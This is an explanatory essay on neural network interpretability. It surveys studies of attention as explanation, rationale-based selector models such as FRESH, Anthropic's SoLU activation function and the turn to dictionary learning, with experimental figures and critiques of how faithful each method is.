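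The early case for interpretability rested on examples. In one, about a boy riding a camel while talking on his phone, only "rides on" and "camel" received any attention, and the model correctly inferred that a boy was riding an animal. Such a short list is easy to read, but giving a word zero weight only removes its hidden state from the weighted average. If the LSTM has already mixed information about that word into the hidden state of a word that does receive attention, the prediction can still depend on it.

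In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested whether this happens. They trained bidirectional LSTMs and small two-layer transformers on IMDb, SST and the hockey and baseball task. They first used gradients to measure how much each word influenced each hidden state, and summarised the spread of influence as an entropy between 0 (one word has all of it) and 1 (all words have an equal share). On IMDb the LSTM's entropy was 0.71 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax. In a review of average length (179 words), an entropy of 0.71 is equivalent to influence spread evenly over about 40 words. So even if sparse attention selects just one hidden state, that state can depend on dozens of words.

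They then compared the attention weights with two sets of gradient scores, one for the importance of the input words and one for that of the hidden states. The table gives the mean Kendall's τ.

| Model and task | Words, softmax | Words, sparsemax | States, softmax | States, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, IMDb | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| LSTM, hockey or baseball | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
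| LSTM, SST | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Transformer, IMDb | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, hockey or baseball | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Sparse attention agreed better with the importance of hidden states in five of the six cases. Some of this gain is automatic, because a state with zero weight contributes nothing to the average and so also has a gradient of zero. Agreement with the importance of words fell in four cases and rose clearly in only one, the LSTM on SST. With leave-one-out scores instead of gradients, agreement with the importance of words changed by less than 0.1. Meister and colleagues also used a version of sparsemax with adjustable sparsity, and on IMDb, agreement with the importance of words declined as sparsity increased.

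They suggested that a model whose attention is restricted can move information into the hidden states that still receive attention. A side experiment supports the idea that training can move information this way. When they forced very different attention on an LSTM with frozen parameters, its accuracy on IMDb fell from 0.90 to 0.76, while a newly trained LSTM with equally different attention stayed at 0.90. They also suggested that sparsity may increase the mixing of words, but their entropy figures don't support this, since entropy was slightly lower with sparsemax in five of six cases. The safer conclusion is that sparse attention leaves the mixing problem unsolved. They called the analysis preliminary, and it covers only three classification tasks.

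Treviso and Martins had reached a more favourable view of attention with a different test. They passed the words that received attention to a simple bag-of-words classifier and counted how often it reproduced the original model's prediction. Attention did better than gradients or leave-one-out scores. But this test, like Wiegreffe and Pinter's simpler network, can't show which words the original model depended on. Treviso and Martins presented the success rate as a criterion of plausibility.

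Researchers have since applied sparse attention inside transformer language models to simplify their circuits. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a single case study, in which a model gives "small" as the opposite of "large". Five attention components in late layers carried 80% of the measured influence of the "large" features on the output "small". The same analysis of an ordinary model produced a much more complicated circuit. This approach traces features within each token's residual stream, so it doesn't have to assume that a position represents only its own word.

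### Attention trained on human judgements

SaLoss, the penalty described in the last section, pulled attention toward scores from a keyword algorithm. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, had earlier used a similar penalty to pull attention toward words that people had marked. Their model received a sentence and two phrases from it, and classified the relation between the phrases. In "I respect my collaborator", the relation from "I" to "my collaborator" is positive, and annotators marked "respect" as the reason, which researchers call a rationale.

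The model was a bidirectional LSTM with attention, and the training objective was:

loss = classification loss + 0.3 · KL(A, α)

The target A divides attention equally among the words of the rationale. If the rationale is just "respect", that word gets a target weight of 1, and if it has four words, each gets 0.25. If there is no relation between the two phrases, every word in the sentence gets an equal share.

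Zhong and colleagues used two datasets. MPQA contains news sentences labelled with who feels what about whom. GFBF ("good for, bad for") contains sentences about whether one person or event helps or harms another. Training the attention raised accuracy from 62.4% to 68.7% on MPQA and from 80.4% to 88.7% on GFBF. When the model also had to detect whether a relation existed, its F-score rose by about five points on both datasets.

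So the model didn't give up accuracy for faithfulness here, but it also had extra information from people. A fairer comparison is a model that used the same annotations for a second task, predicting which words belonged to the rationale. It reached only 63.0% on MPQA and 85.1% on GFBF, so the annotations helped more when they were used to guide attention.

To test faithfulness, Zhong and colleagues replaced each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word. They treated the word whose replacement lowered the model's confidence most as the most influential, then added up the attention on all the words that received more attention than it did. A lower sum indicates more faithful attention, and a random ranking would give about 0.5.

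On GFBF, training the attention on rationales improved it greatly. Without this training, when the model predicted correctly, the most influential word ranked 8.5th by attention on average, and the words ranked above it received 0.78 of the attention. This was worse than random. In "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare and is too expensive", for example, the attention fell on the target, Medicare, but moved to "hurt" after training. Across the dataset, training improved the most influential word's average rank to 2.0 and reduced the attention on words ranked above it to 0.10. With only 100 rationales, the figures were 2.1 and 0.12.

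On MPQA, crowd workers compared heat maps of trained and untrained attention on examples that both models classified correctly. They called the trained attention sensible 93.3% of the time and the untrained attention 87.9%. They preferred the trained version in 34.7% of comparisons and the untrained one in 18.0%, and the rest were draws. But in the trained model, the most influential word ranked only 17th by attention on average, and the words above it received 0.688 of the attention. The trained heat maps were more plausible, but they were worse than random at locating the most influential word. The main text gives no faithfulness figures for untrained attention on MPQA, so it is unclear whether training affected faithfulness there.

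Zhong and colleagues suspected that the annotations caused the difference between the datasets. GFBF rationales average less than two words, while those in MPQA average more than four and include words the model may not need, such as "over" in "dissatisfaction over". This can only be part of the explanation. If the attention had matched a four-word rationale and the most influential word had been one of the four, that word would have ranked fourth at worst by attention. Its average position was 17, so either the model often depended most on a word outside the rationale, or training hadn't moved enough attention onto the rationale. The penalty acts only on the attention weights, so the LSTM could still bring information from other words into the hidden states at the marked positions.

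Guided attention can also make an explanation worse. Tutek and Šnajder cite Pruthi and colleagues' finding that developers can train attention to mislead readers while keeping the model accurate.

### Predicting from selected words only

Hidden states can't mix in words that the model never receives. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, therefore divided the model into a selector and a predictor (they called them the generator and the encoder). The selector processes the whole text and gives each word a probability of being kept. It then samples a set of words using these probabilities. The predictor receives only those words and makes the prediction. Both parts train together to minimise:

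cost = prediction error + λ₁ · (number of words kept) + λ₂ · (number of switches between kept and dropped words)

In "a wasted evening", keeping "wasted evening" counts as two words and one switch, while keeping "a" and "evening" counts as two words and two switches. The last term therefore favours phrases over scattered words. Each word is either kept or dropped, so no gradient passes through the choice, and training has to estimate one from many sampled selections.

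Lei and colleagues tested the method on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. In about 1,000 of the reviews, annotators had recorded which aspect each sentence described. When the model predicted the rating for appearance, 96.3% of the words it kept came from sentences about appearance, compared with 80.6% of the words chosen by an attention model. The figures were 95.1% and 88.4% for smell, and 80.2% and 65.3% for palate.

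These figures measure agreement with human annotators, so they are evidence of plausibility. They also depend on how the training data was chosen. Reviewers who like a beer's smell tend to like its taste too, so Lei and colleagues trained on a subset of reviews in which the ratings were less correlated. On the full data, a model might predict the smell rating from praise of the taste, and a selection that faithfully showed this would score badly.

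In these experiments, models that kept only a few words lost little performance. Their error in predicting beer ratings was close to the full-text model's. On the task of finding similar questions on the AskUbuntu forum, a model that used the full body of the question scored 53.0 on a ranking measure. A model that kept 11.6% of the words scored 54.6, apparently because it dropped irrelevant detail.

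Treviso and Martins got worse results when they trained Lei and colleagues' design for comparison with their own models. It scored 81.99% on SST and 86.99% on IMDb, below both an ordinary LSTM-style model with softmax attention (86.16% and 91.79%) and a linear bag-of-words classifier (82.54% and 88.96%). As with the diversity LSTM on SST, the interpretable model had lost all the accuracy that the more complex architecture gained by processing words in context.

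### A simpler way to train the two parts

The four researchers from both sides of the attention debate jointly introduced FRESH in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2020). The method trains its parts one after another. First, a BERT-style model learns the task from the full text and scores each word's importance based on its attention or gradients. Next, a simple rule keeps either the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring continuous passage. Finally, a new classifier trains on the kept text alone.

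The importance scores don't have to be faithful to the first model, because the final classifier can use only the words it receives. The table shows macro F1 for the best variant of each method, averaged over random seeds.

| Task | Text kept | Full text | FRESH | Lei and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| AG News | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Clinical trial abstracts | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
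| Film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| MultiRC | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

Jain and colleagues describe FRESH as performing nearly as well as the full-text model. That is accurate for film reviews and MultiRC, where FRESH lost one point, but it lost nine on SST. An average SST sentence has 17 words, so keeping 20% leaves only three or four, and dropping the rest can easily remove a negation. Long texts repeat more of their content, so dropping words is less likely to remove something essential.

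The choice of scoring method also matters. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) reports that a FRESH classifier on Yelp reviews reached 97.1 with DeepLift scores, compared with 96.9 for the full text.

FRESH was also more stable than Lei and colleagues' method. Across five random seeds on SST, its F1 with attention scores stayed between 0.80 and 0.82, while the better variant of theirs ranged from 0.47 to 0.84. Jain and colleagues found that jointly trained models tended to keep either the whole text or nothing, so they had to impose a length limit when testing.

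People also classified 100 film reviews from the extracts. They were right for 92% of the continuous passages from FRESH, but also for 84% of random passages of the same length. On MultiRC the figures were 69% and 65%. Readers can often work out the answer from a random passage, so success on this test is weak evidence that the method found the important part.

### What the guarantee leaves out

FRESH guarantees that the final classifier used only words in the extract, which heat maps of ordinary attention don't guarantee. But this doesn't apply to the selector, which reads the whole text. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't explain why the selector kept particular words or how the classifier uses them.

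This gap can matter a great deal. Suppose a review reads "I expected a wasted evening and was wrong". A selector could process the whole sentence, compute that it is positive and keep only "evening". If it usually keeps "wasted" for negative reviews and "evening" for positive ones, the predictor will learn to treat "evening" as a sign of a positive review. The extract then shows exactly what the predictor used, but it omits "was wrong", which the selector used to decide that the review was positive.

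Joint training makes such arrangements easier, because the selector and predictor adapt to each other. *FR* (2022) identifies a related weakness in Lei and colleagues' design, where the predictor can overfit to uninformative words from the selector. It proposes that the two parts share an encoder. FRESH reduces the risk by giving its selector no feedback from the final classifier. But the selector's scores come from a model that was trained on the labels and processed the full text, so the choice of words can still carry information about the words left out.

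Explaining that choice would require explaining the attention or gradients of a BERT-style model over the whole text, which is the problem that started the debate.

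## What do the attention studies predict for later efforts, and how far does the comparison hold?

The attention studies suggest four predictions about training any network to be interpretable:

1. The cost of a constraint depends on whether the task needs what the constraint removes. A small cost on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence about hard ones.
2. Computation moves. When training makes one part of a network readable, unconstrained parts can do the work that it no longer does.
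3. Training improves the property it targets, and results on other tests of faithfulness need not improve with it.
4. If a post-hoc method can answer the same question about an ordinary model, the cost of special training needs a justification that only design can provide.

These predictions are inferences from experiments on LSTMs and small transformers, but other researchers have drawn parts of the comparison. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) used the failure of attention to warn against trusting newer methods that train models to be explainable, in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) discussed sparse attention and sparse weights side by side in *Toward Transparent AI*. Hidden drawbacks and computation that moves elsewhere in the network are likely to matter at least as much in language models. The last prediction is less certain, because it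 depends on whether post-hoc methods can explain mechanisms as well as they can rank words.

### Costs that easy tasks don't reveal

A constraint takes some ability away from the model. Spreading an LSTM's hidden states apart or tying them to their words limits how they can use context, but on SST the LSTM had gained little from context, so it had little to lose. Training a transformer to avoid superposition would take away its ability to store more features than it has neurons. In the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, features shared dimensions only when they were rare. If large models work the same way, they should get worse mainly at handling rare facts and unusual words, and hardly at all at common patterns such as closing a bracket.

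Average performance can hide such harm. Language models are trained to minimize cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. Suppose a constraint lowers that probability from 0.50 to 0.18 for one token in a hundred and changes nothing else. The loss on those tokens rises by 1.0, but the average loss rises by only 0.01.

Other interpretable designs have run into similar limits. Capsule networks are image classifiers in which each group of neurons represents one feature. Räuker and colleagues reported in 2022 that these networks did impressively on handwritten digits but had not become competitive on anything harder than CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs. Concept bottleneck models first predict a list of named concepts and then base the final prediction on those concepts alone. In their survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability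 of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) note that these models often lose accuracy because the bottleneck can discard useful information that isn't on the list. They are optimistic that interpretable models can remain competitive, but they name a drawback or difficulty for each of the five design approaches they cover. Claims of competitive performance are hard to assess without knowing what the tasks required.

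The prediction would be wrong if constrained models lost about as much performance on tasks that don't need the missing ability as on tasks that do.

### Where the computation can go

Training adjusts all of a network's parameters to lower the loss, but a penalty for interpretability usually applies to only some of them. If another part of the network can carry the same information without a penalty, nothing in training keeps that information in the readable part.

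*Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (2020) describes one way this can happen, which it calls combinatorial shortcuts. The layers after the attention mechanism can predict the label from the position of the word with the most attention, whatever that word means. A model might put its attention on the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one. Choosing one of eight positions can convey three bits, and a positive or negative label needs only one. The heat map would then show which label the model chose but not why.

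The selectors that pass only part of a text to a predictor have the same weakness, and it has reappeared in newer work. Madsen and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Jethani and colleagues that an explanation model trained together with a prediction model often learns to encode the prediction. Researchers who work on concept bottlenecks describe a similar problem, called leakage, in which information gets through a bottleneck that should block it.

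Some models include the bypass by design. A hybrid concept bottleneck computes its prediction as y = f(c, z), where c holds the named concepts and z is an unconstrained vector that restores some of the lost accuracy. CB-LLM, a version for language models, uses adversarial training to remove information about the concepts from z. But z can still contain anything else the prediction depends on, so even accurate concepts may be only part of the explanation. Gao and colleagues accept that such designs give up some fidelity in exchange for capability.

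Barez and colleagues argue that constraining one part of a network may not remove the incentive to compress features into superposition. They see this as a reason to constrain the whole network.

To refute the prediction, researchers would need to compare the unconstrained parts of the network before and after the special training. If those parts did no more of the task than before, and performance didn't drop, the computation hadn't moved into them. One such result could be luck, but the same result across several methods and tasks would be strong evidence against the prediction.

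### Why one kind of faithfulness doesn't guarantee another

An optimiser improves the quantity in its objective by whatever route is easiest. Sparse attention matched the importance of hidden states better, but usually not the importance of words. Attention trained on human rationales looked sensible on MPQA without being faithful. Sometimes an untargeted measure also improves, as when spreading hidden states apart raised the agreement between attention and gradients on several datasets. In later efforts, such improvements should be irregular. Consistent gains across tasks, on tests chosen in advance and kept out of the training objective, would refute this prediction.

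Jacovi and Goldberg provide a reason to expect irregular results. They found that tests of faithfulness rest on three different assumptions:

- The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- The prediction assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently.

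An explanation can satisfy one assumption and violate another. For example, a heat map might barely change between similar reviews, as the prediction assumption requires, but still fail on "not bad", where each word's effect depends on the other.

Training directly for faithfulness doesn't remove the difficulty. Madsen and colleagues point out that the objective has to use a relaxed measure of faithfulness that an optimiser can work with, and that the method depends on this measure being close enough to actual faithfulness. They also describe training the model in a way that makes the test itself more reliable, without rewarding the model for a high score. Deleting words to measure their importance normally produces texts unlike anything in the training data. If the model also trains on texts with missing words, a change in its prediction is less likely to come from the strangeness of the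 input.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* combines this idea with a second condition, that importance scores must predict the effects of interventions within a stated tolerance. A model can therefore be faithful under this definition for one set of interventions but not for another.

Weight sparsity is an early example of a gain that didn't extend to other measures. Räuker and colleagues explained that sparse weights make the relationships between neurons easier to analyse, but they cited a study of pruned networks that found individual neurons no easier to interpret. They reported the same lack of improvement for sparse attention, citing Meister and colleagues. That summary is loose, because Meister and colleagues didn't test whether individual neurons were interpretable.

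Chaszczewicz found the same sequence in research on image saliency maps, attention and explanations for graph networks. A method first succeeds in a simple setting, better tests then cast doubt on it, and further tests give conflicting results. She chose these cases to illustrate the sequence, so they can't show how common it is. But work on sparse weights already shows the start of it: *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* questions whether readable circuits show what the full model does.

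### What an ordinary model already offers

Bastings and Filippova, whom Madsen and colleagues cite, asked in the title of a 2020 paper, "Why use attention as explanation when we have saliency methods?" Saliency methods, such as gradients, can rank the words in a text by importance for any ordinary LSTM. They have their own faults, but they don't require retraining the model or accepting lower accuracy.

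Practical drawbacks also affect whether anyone uses a method. Madsen and colleagues observe that companies prefer general-purpose models and think about interpretability later, so researchers who design interpretable models are always catching up. Räuker and colleagues list extra computation and incompatibility with standard software among the drawbacks that could lead developers to choose less interpretable systems.

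The principle that a sacrifice needs a justification reflects an expectation that post-hoc methods will often do the job about as well. An experiment could refute this expectation, though not the principle itself. It would compare a specially trained model with an ordinary one that performs equally well and took the same compute to train. Special training would have provided something extra if explanations of the specially trained model passed tests that the best post-hoc explanations of the ordinary model failed.

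By Gao and colleagues' definition, the readable components of an interpretable model lie on the path to the output, so changing them changes the result directly. Researchers using post-hoc tools often study an approximation instead. Attention weights also lie on that path, but that didn't make them faithful. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* argues more specifically that post-hoc methods simplify computations that researchers only partly understand, so the resulting circuits may reflect the chosen simplifications as well as the model's real mechanisms.

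### Two communities with similar methods

The newer research did not grow out of the attention studies, so we can't assume it has absorbed their lessons, as Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) explain in *Mechanistic?*. (Wiegreffe also co-wrote "Attention is not not Explanation".) Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in work on image models, to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps. When he and his colleagues turned to language models in 2021, natural language processing already had its own interpretability community, with a popular workshop since 2018 and a conference track since 2020.

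The newcomers often came from outside the field, and many wanted to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. The reading lists in popular beginners' guides began with work from 2021 or 2022, after the attention debate and most of the retraining experiments. Established researchers complained that the newcomers were rediscovering existing methods. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes this clash and concludes that it led to a productive dialogue.

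Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the newer community's goals and methods in language research directly continued the older community's work. Both communities have studied attention heads, individual neurons and sparse representations, and have argued about correlation and causation. This overlap makes the comparison reasonable, but it doesn't guarantee similar results.

Kadem and Zheng don't count visualisation or correlational analysis of attention as mechanistic interpretability, which they think requires causal intervention. This requirement doesn't fully separate the two bodies of work, because the attention studies also shuffled weights and erased hidden states to see how the output changed. Saphra and Wiegreffe think newer studies of attention patterns more often support their claims with causal tests, which is a difference of degree.

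### From small classifiers to language models

Most of the attention studies used small classifiers with a single attention layer and explained predictions in terms of input words. The newer projects train language models and try to explain internal mechanisms.

The prediction that constraints will reduce performance is stronger for language models, because they have to continue almost any kind of text and so have many more abilities that a constraint could damage. A larger model might compensate with its extra parameters, but it would need more computation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), a paper about the reasoning that language models write out before answering, observes that performance often drops as weights or activations become sparser. Working out which abilities were lost is harder than it was for LSTMs, because there is no equivalent of the simple MLP that couldn't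 use context at all.

Whether computation moves to unconstrained parts of a network depends on how much of the network the constraint covers. In a transformer, the residual stream bypasses every component, so constraining one component leaves many other routes. Weight-sparse training constrains the whole network and leaves fewer routes. The attention studies therefore give less reason to expect computation to move in that case, although limiting the number of connections doesn't control what each remaining connection carries.

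Attention's particular failure as an explanation doesn't carry over to circuits, which don't assume, as heat maps do, that each hidden state stands for its own word. The model assumption also makes little sense for mechanisms, because two networks can produce the same outputs through different computations, and their circuits should then differ. So an equally accurate model with a different circuit doesn't count against a circuit explanation, though one with different attention did count against attention as the single explanation of a prediction.

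But the broader prediction about tests still holds, because researchers still have to choose what to measure. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against judging faithfulness by correct answers, since an explanation should also account for a model's mistakes. Scoring a circuit by how well it performs the task goes against this advice. A circuit could score well even if it reached the right answers in a different way from the model or failed to reproduce the model's errors.

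Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies the model and will be wrong for some inputs. A single counterexample therefore proves little. They propose grading faithfulness by model and task, or by region of the input space. A circuit might match the model on short sentences built from one template, for example, but diverge from it on ordinary prose. One circuit, whether faithful or unfaithful, wouldn't settle the prediction about tests. Researchers would need to know how often circuits are faithful and for which inputs.

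The comparison is weakest for post-hoc methods. Gradients and attention both rank words, so they are direct alternatives. A common post-hoc tool for studying mechanisms is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as combinations of a few features. It reproduces those activations only approximately, so it may miss some of the model's computation. Post-hoc methods may therefore not yet explain the same thing as a circuit in a specially trained model. That circuit, however, explains only the model it came from, so it can explain a system in public use only if developers deploy that model or show that the deployed one works the same way.

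## What did the SoLU activation function make readable, and what did it hide?

In 2022 Anthropic tried to make a transformer's MLP neurons readable by changing the activation function. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reported in *Softmax Linear Units* that many more neurons looked interpretable at a glance and that the models performed as well as ordinary ones. But this performance depended on an extra normalisation step, which probably made features that were spread across many neurons harder to see while still letting them influence the output. By late 2023 a team at Anthropic had concluded that changes to training couldn't prevent polysemantic neurons, and was analysing ordinary models instead. Other researchers have kept trying to train interpretable models, using much wider layers in which most neurons output exactly zero. Their results are better, but mostly come from small models.

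### Making neurons compete

Many transformers use an activation function called GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU. It multiplies each number by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on that number alone. SoLU, the softmax linear unit, computes the factors with softmax, the function that also produces attention weights:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Here x is the list of numbers for all the neurons in one MLP block. The factors add up to 1, so a neuron can keep more of its value only if the others keep less.

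Suppose the block has four neurons. If the input is (4, 0, 0, 0), the first neuron's factor is 0.95 and its output is 3.8. If the input is (1, 1, 0, 0), the two active neurons each have a factor of 0.37 and an output of 0.37. SoLU increases the ratio between the largest entries of the two inputs from four to ten. In general, a feature spread evenly across n neurons keeps at most 1/n of its size, while a feature with its own neuron can keep nearly all of it. This favours models in which important features have their own neurons.

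On its own, SoLU seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller, and performance dropped more in larger models. Elhage and colleagues thought the superposition hypothesis would predict this.

### An extra step that removed the cost

The researchers then added LayerNorm after SoLU. LayerNorm, a standard operation in transformers, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry and divides the results by their standard deviation. They hoped it would correct the scale of the activations and make training easier. With LayerNorm, the performance penalty disappeared. SoLU models with 10 million to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size, and training slowed by less than 1%.

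A calculation with the same four neurons shows why this recovery is suspicious. (It leaves out the learned scaling that usually follows LayerNorm.)

| Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.8, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| (1, 1, 0, 4) | (0.04, 0.04, 0, 3.6) | (−0.57, −0.57, −0.60, 1.73) |

LayerNorm rescales every vector to a variance of 1. Before this step, the signal spread over two neurons was a tenth the size of the single-neuron signal. Afterward, its entries are more than half as large as the single-neuron signal's. The last row adds a strong fourth neuron to the same spread-out signal, which then stays suppressed. The two neurons that carry it differ from the silent third neuron by only 0.03. A spread-out feature can therefore still influence the rest of the model, but mainly when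 no single neuron is strongly active.

The algebra leads to an even odder result. Multiplying every entry of a vector by the same positive number doesn't change what LayerNorm produces. The denominator of softmax is such a number, so it cancels out:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))

Elhage and colleagues point out that a model trained with x · exp(x) instead of SoLU would behave identically. Dividing by the softmax denominator changes only the activations before LayerNorm, which are the ones they tried to interpret. The exponential still affects the model, because x · exp(x) grows much faster than x, so the largest entry in a vector dominates the others.

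"Softmax Linear Units" also compares the models with LayerNorm to ordinary models on seven benchmarks and finds no consistent difference. The SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. The TriviaQA result fits the expectation that recall of rare facts would decline most, but one benchmark out of seven is weak evidence. Testing SoLU without LayerNorm would be more informative, but the paper reports only the overall penalty for that version.

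### What people could read in the neurons

To find out whether SoLU neurons were more interpretable, Elhage and colleagues compared SoLU and ordinary models at five sizes, from 1 to 64 layers. They picked 60 neurons at random from each model. For each neuron, an evaluator saw about 20 text snippets that activated it strongly, with the tokens shaded by strength of activation. The evaluators had co-written the paper, but they didn't know which model a neuron came from. They had one or two minutes to decide whether a single rule or category, such as phrases about music, explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

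In models with up to 40 layers, the evaluators judged about 35% of the ordinary neurons and 60% of the SoLU neurons interpretable. At 64 layers, the figures were 33% and 42%. Elhage and colleagues suggested that neurons in the largest model may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise, or that SoLU has less effect in very deep networks.

The samples were too small to show whether there was a gain at 64 layers. The difference there was about five neurons, with a standard error of roughly nine percentage points, so the true gain could be zero or about as large as in the smaller models. The 25-point gain is much harder to attribute to chance because it appeared at four model sizes.

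Another 60 neurons came from a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU. The share judged interpretable was about halfway between the shares for the ordinary and SoLU models. The extra LayerNorm may therefore account for some of the improvement, though "halfway" is a rough estimate from one sample of 60 neurons.

The new models also helped with more open-ended exploration. In a one-layer model, one neuron responded to base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of mixed letters and digits. Neurons in such a model affect the output directly, so the researchers could check their interpretation against the neuron's effect on the next token. As expected, the neuron made fragments of mixed-case strings more likely and common English words less likely. This is stronger evidence for the interpretation than a shared theme in the inputs alone.

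In larger models, early neurons often assembled words from tokens. One responded to the end of "Trending", which the model received as "Trend" and "ing". Three others responded to the word "die", one each in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. Late neurons turned words back into tokens. One responded to "st" and made "rag" more likely, as a step towards writing "stragglers". In the middle layers, one neuron responded to numbers only when they counted people. Elhage and colleagues had made almost no progress with early MLP neurons in ordinary models, despite considerable effort, but they didn't systematically compare SoLU models with ordinary ones in this part of the work.

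### The features in the weak activations

Elhage and colleagues suspected that SoLU models had two tiers of features. Features with their own neurons would dominate the activations whenever they were present. The others would be spread across many neurons and take effect only after LayerNorm had enlarged them.

To look for this second tier, "Softmax Linear Units" compared examples from every level of activation, not just the strongest, before and after LayerNorm. Neurons that had seemed interpretable responded to many more unrelated examples after LayerNorm, especially at weak activations.

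One author then looked closely at a single neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", particularly when these words described parts of the body. He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. Among the weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm than before. The test was informal, and he knew whether each example came from before or after LayerNorm, but Elhage and colleagues considered the effect too striking to be explained by bias alone.

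One would expect this pattern if LayerNorm brought back features that SoLU had suppressed, but the pattern doesn't show how much the model depends on them. The main evidence for that is the recovery in performance, which could also have come partly from the easier training that LayerNorm was meant to provide. A more direct experiment would set the weak activations to zero before LayerNorm and measure how much the loss rises. A large rise would show that the model depends heavily on them.

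According to Elhage and colleagues, SoLU made some features easier to study but probably made others harder to study than in an ordinary model. Someone who looked only at the activations before LayerNorm might wrongly believe that they had found every feature. Barez and colleagues use this episode to argue that constraints should apply to the whole network.

The same problem affects the study of 60 neurons per model. In a caveat added after publication, Elhage and colleagues wrote that they now considered its measure a poor guide for experiments on architecture. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning when strongly active would usually have one meaning in general. Later experiments made this seem less likely, at least when researchers try to give the strong activations a single meaning.

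If training moved every unrelated use of the "left" and "right" neuron into its weak activations, an evaluator who saw only the strongest examples would call the neuron interpretable, even though the model still used it for other things. The shading of the snippets may have added to the effect, because SoLU shrinks weak activations, which makes unrelated tokens look paler. One evaluator, who was less willing to ignore small activations, judged only about 20% of the ordinary neurons interpretable but still accepted about 60% of the SoLU neurons. The SoLU neurons may really have had fewer unrelated uses, or SoLU may have made those uses harder to see.

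### Why Anthropic turned to dictionary learning

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes attempts at Anthropic to enforce sparsity more strictly than SoLU did, including models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. Such a model has no superposition, because it can't represent a feature as a combination of neurons, but its neurons could still be polysemantic.

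To see why, suppose that exactly one of four features, A, B, C or D, is present at each position in a text. The four are equally common, and the one present determines the next token. The model has a single neuron, which is either on or off.

If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts the next token perfectly a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, it splits its prediction evenly among three tokens, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss, so training to predict the next token will favour it.

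Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to architecture can't produce a fully monosemantic language model, and they called the approach "non-viable". They had expected it to work but to make the model perform much worse. They would have valued such a model for research even if the loss in performance had made it impractical to use.

They turned to dictionary learning, which leaves the trained model as it is and searches for features in its activations. Their sparse autoencoder approximates each activation vector x as a sum of directions dᵢ, each multiplied by a feature activation fᵢ, plus a constant vector b:

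x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Training minimises the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty on the feature activations, so that only a few features are active at once. The incentive in the example does not apply to the autoencoder, because its target is the activation vector rather than the next token. Under squared error, combining features may bring no advantage, and separate features sometimes do better.

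Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors and studied one set of 4,096 features in detail. They also examined features across the full range of activation, which addressed the weakness of the SoLU study.

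Their argument against changing the architecture is narrower than the word "non-viable" suggests, because it applies only when there are more useful features than neurons. With four neurons in the example, every feature could have its own and the loss would be zero. Even without more neurons, reserving the neuron for A would be the better choice if A were present half the time. Any language model probably does have more useful features than neurons, but a wider layer should reduce the pressure to combine features.

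### Wider layers with exact zeros

Several later designs combine width with sparsity. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trains a five-layer model on simple children's stories. Each MLP block has 8,192 neurons, 32 times the width of the residual stream, but keeps only the eight largest activations for each token and sets the rest to exactly zero. Rescaling can't restore those zeroed activations, whereas LayerNorm could enlarge the weak activations that SoLU had only made small.

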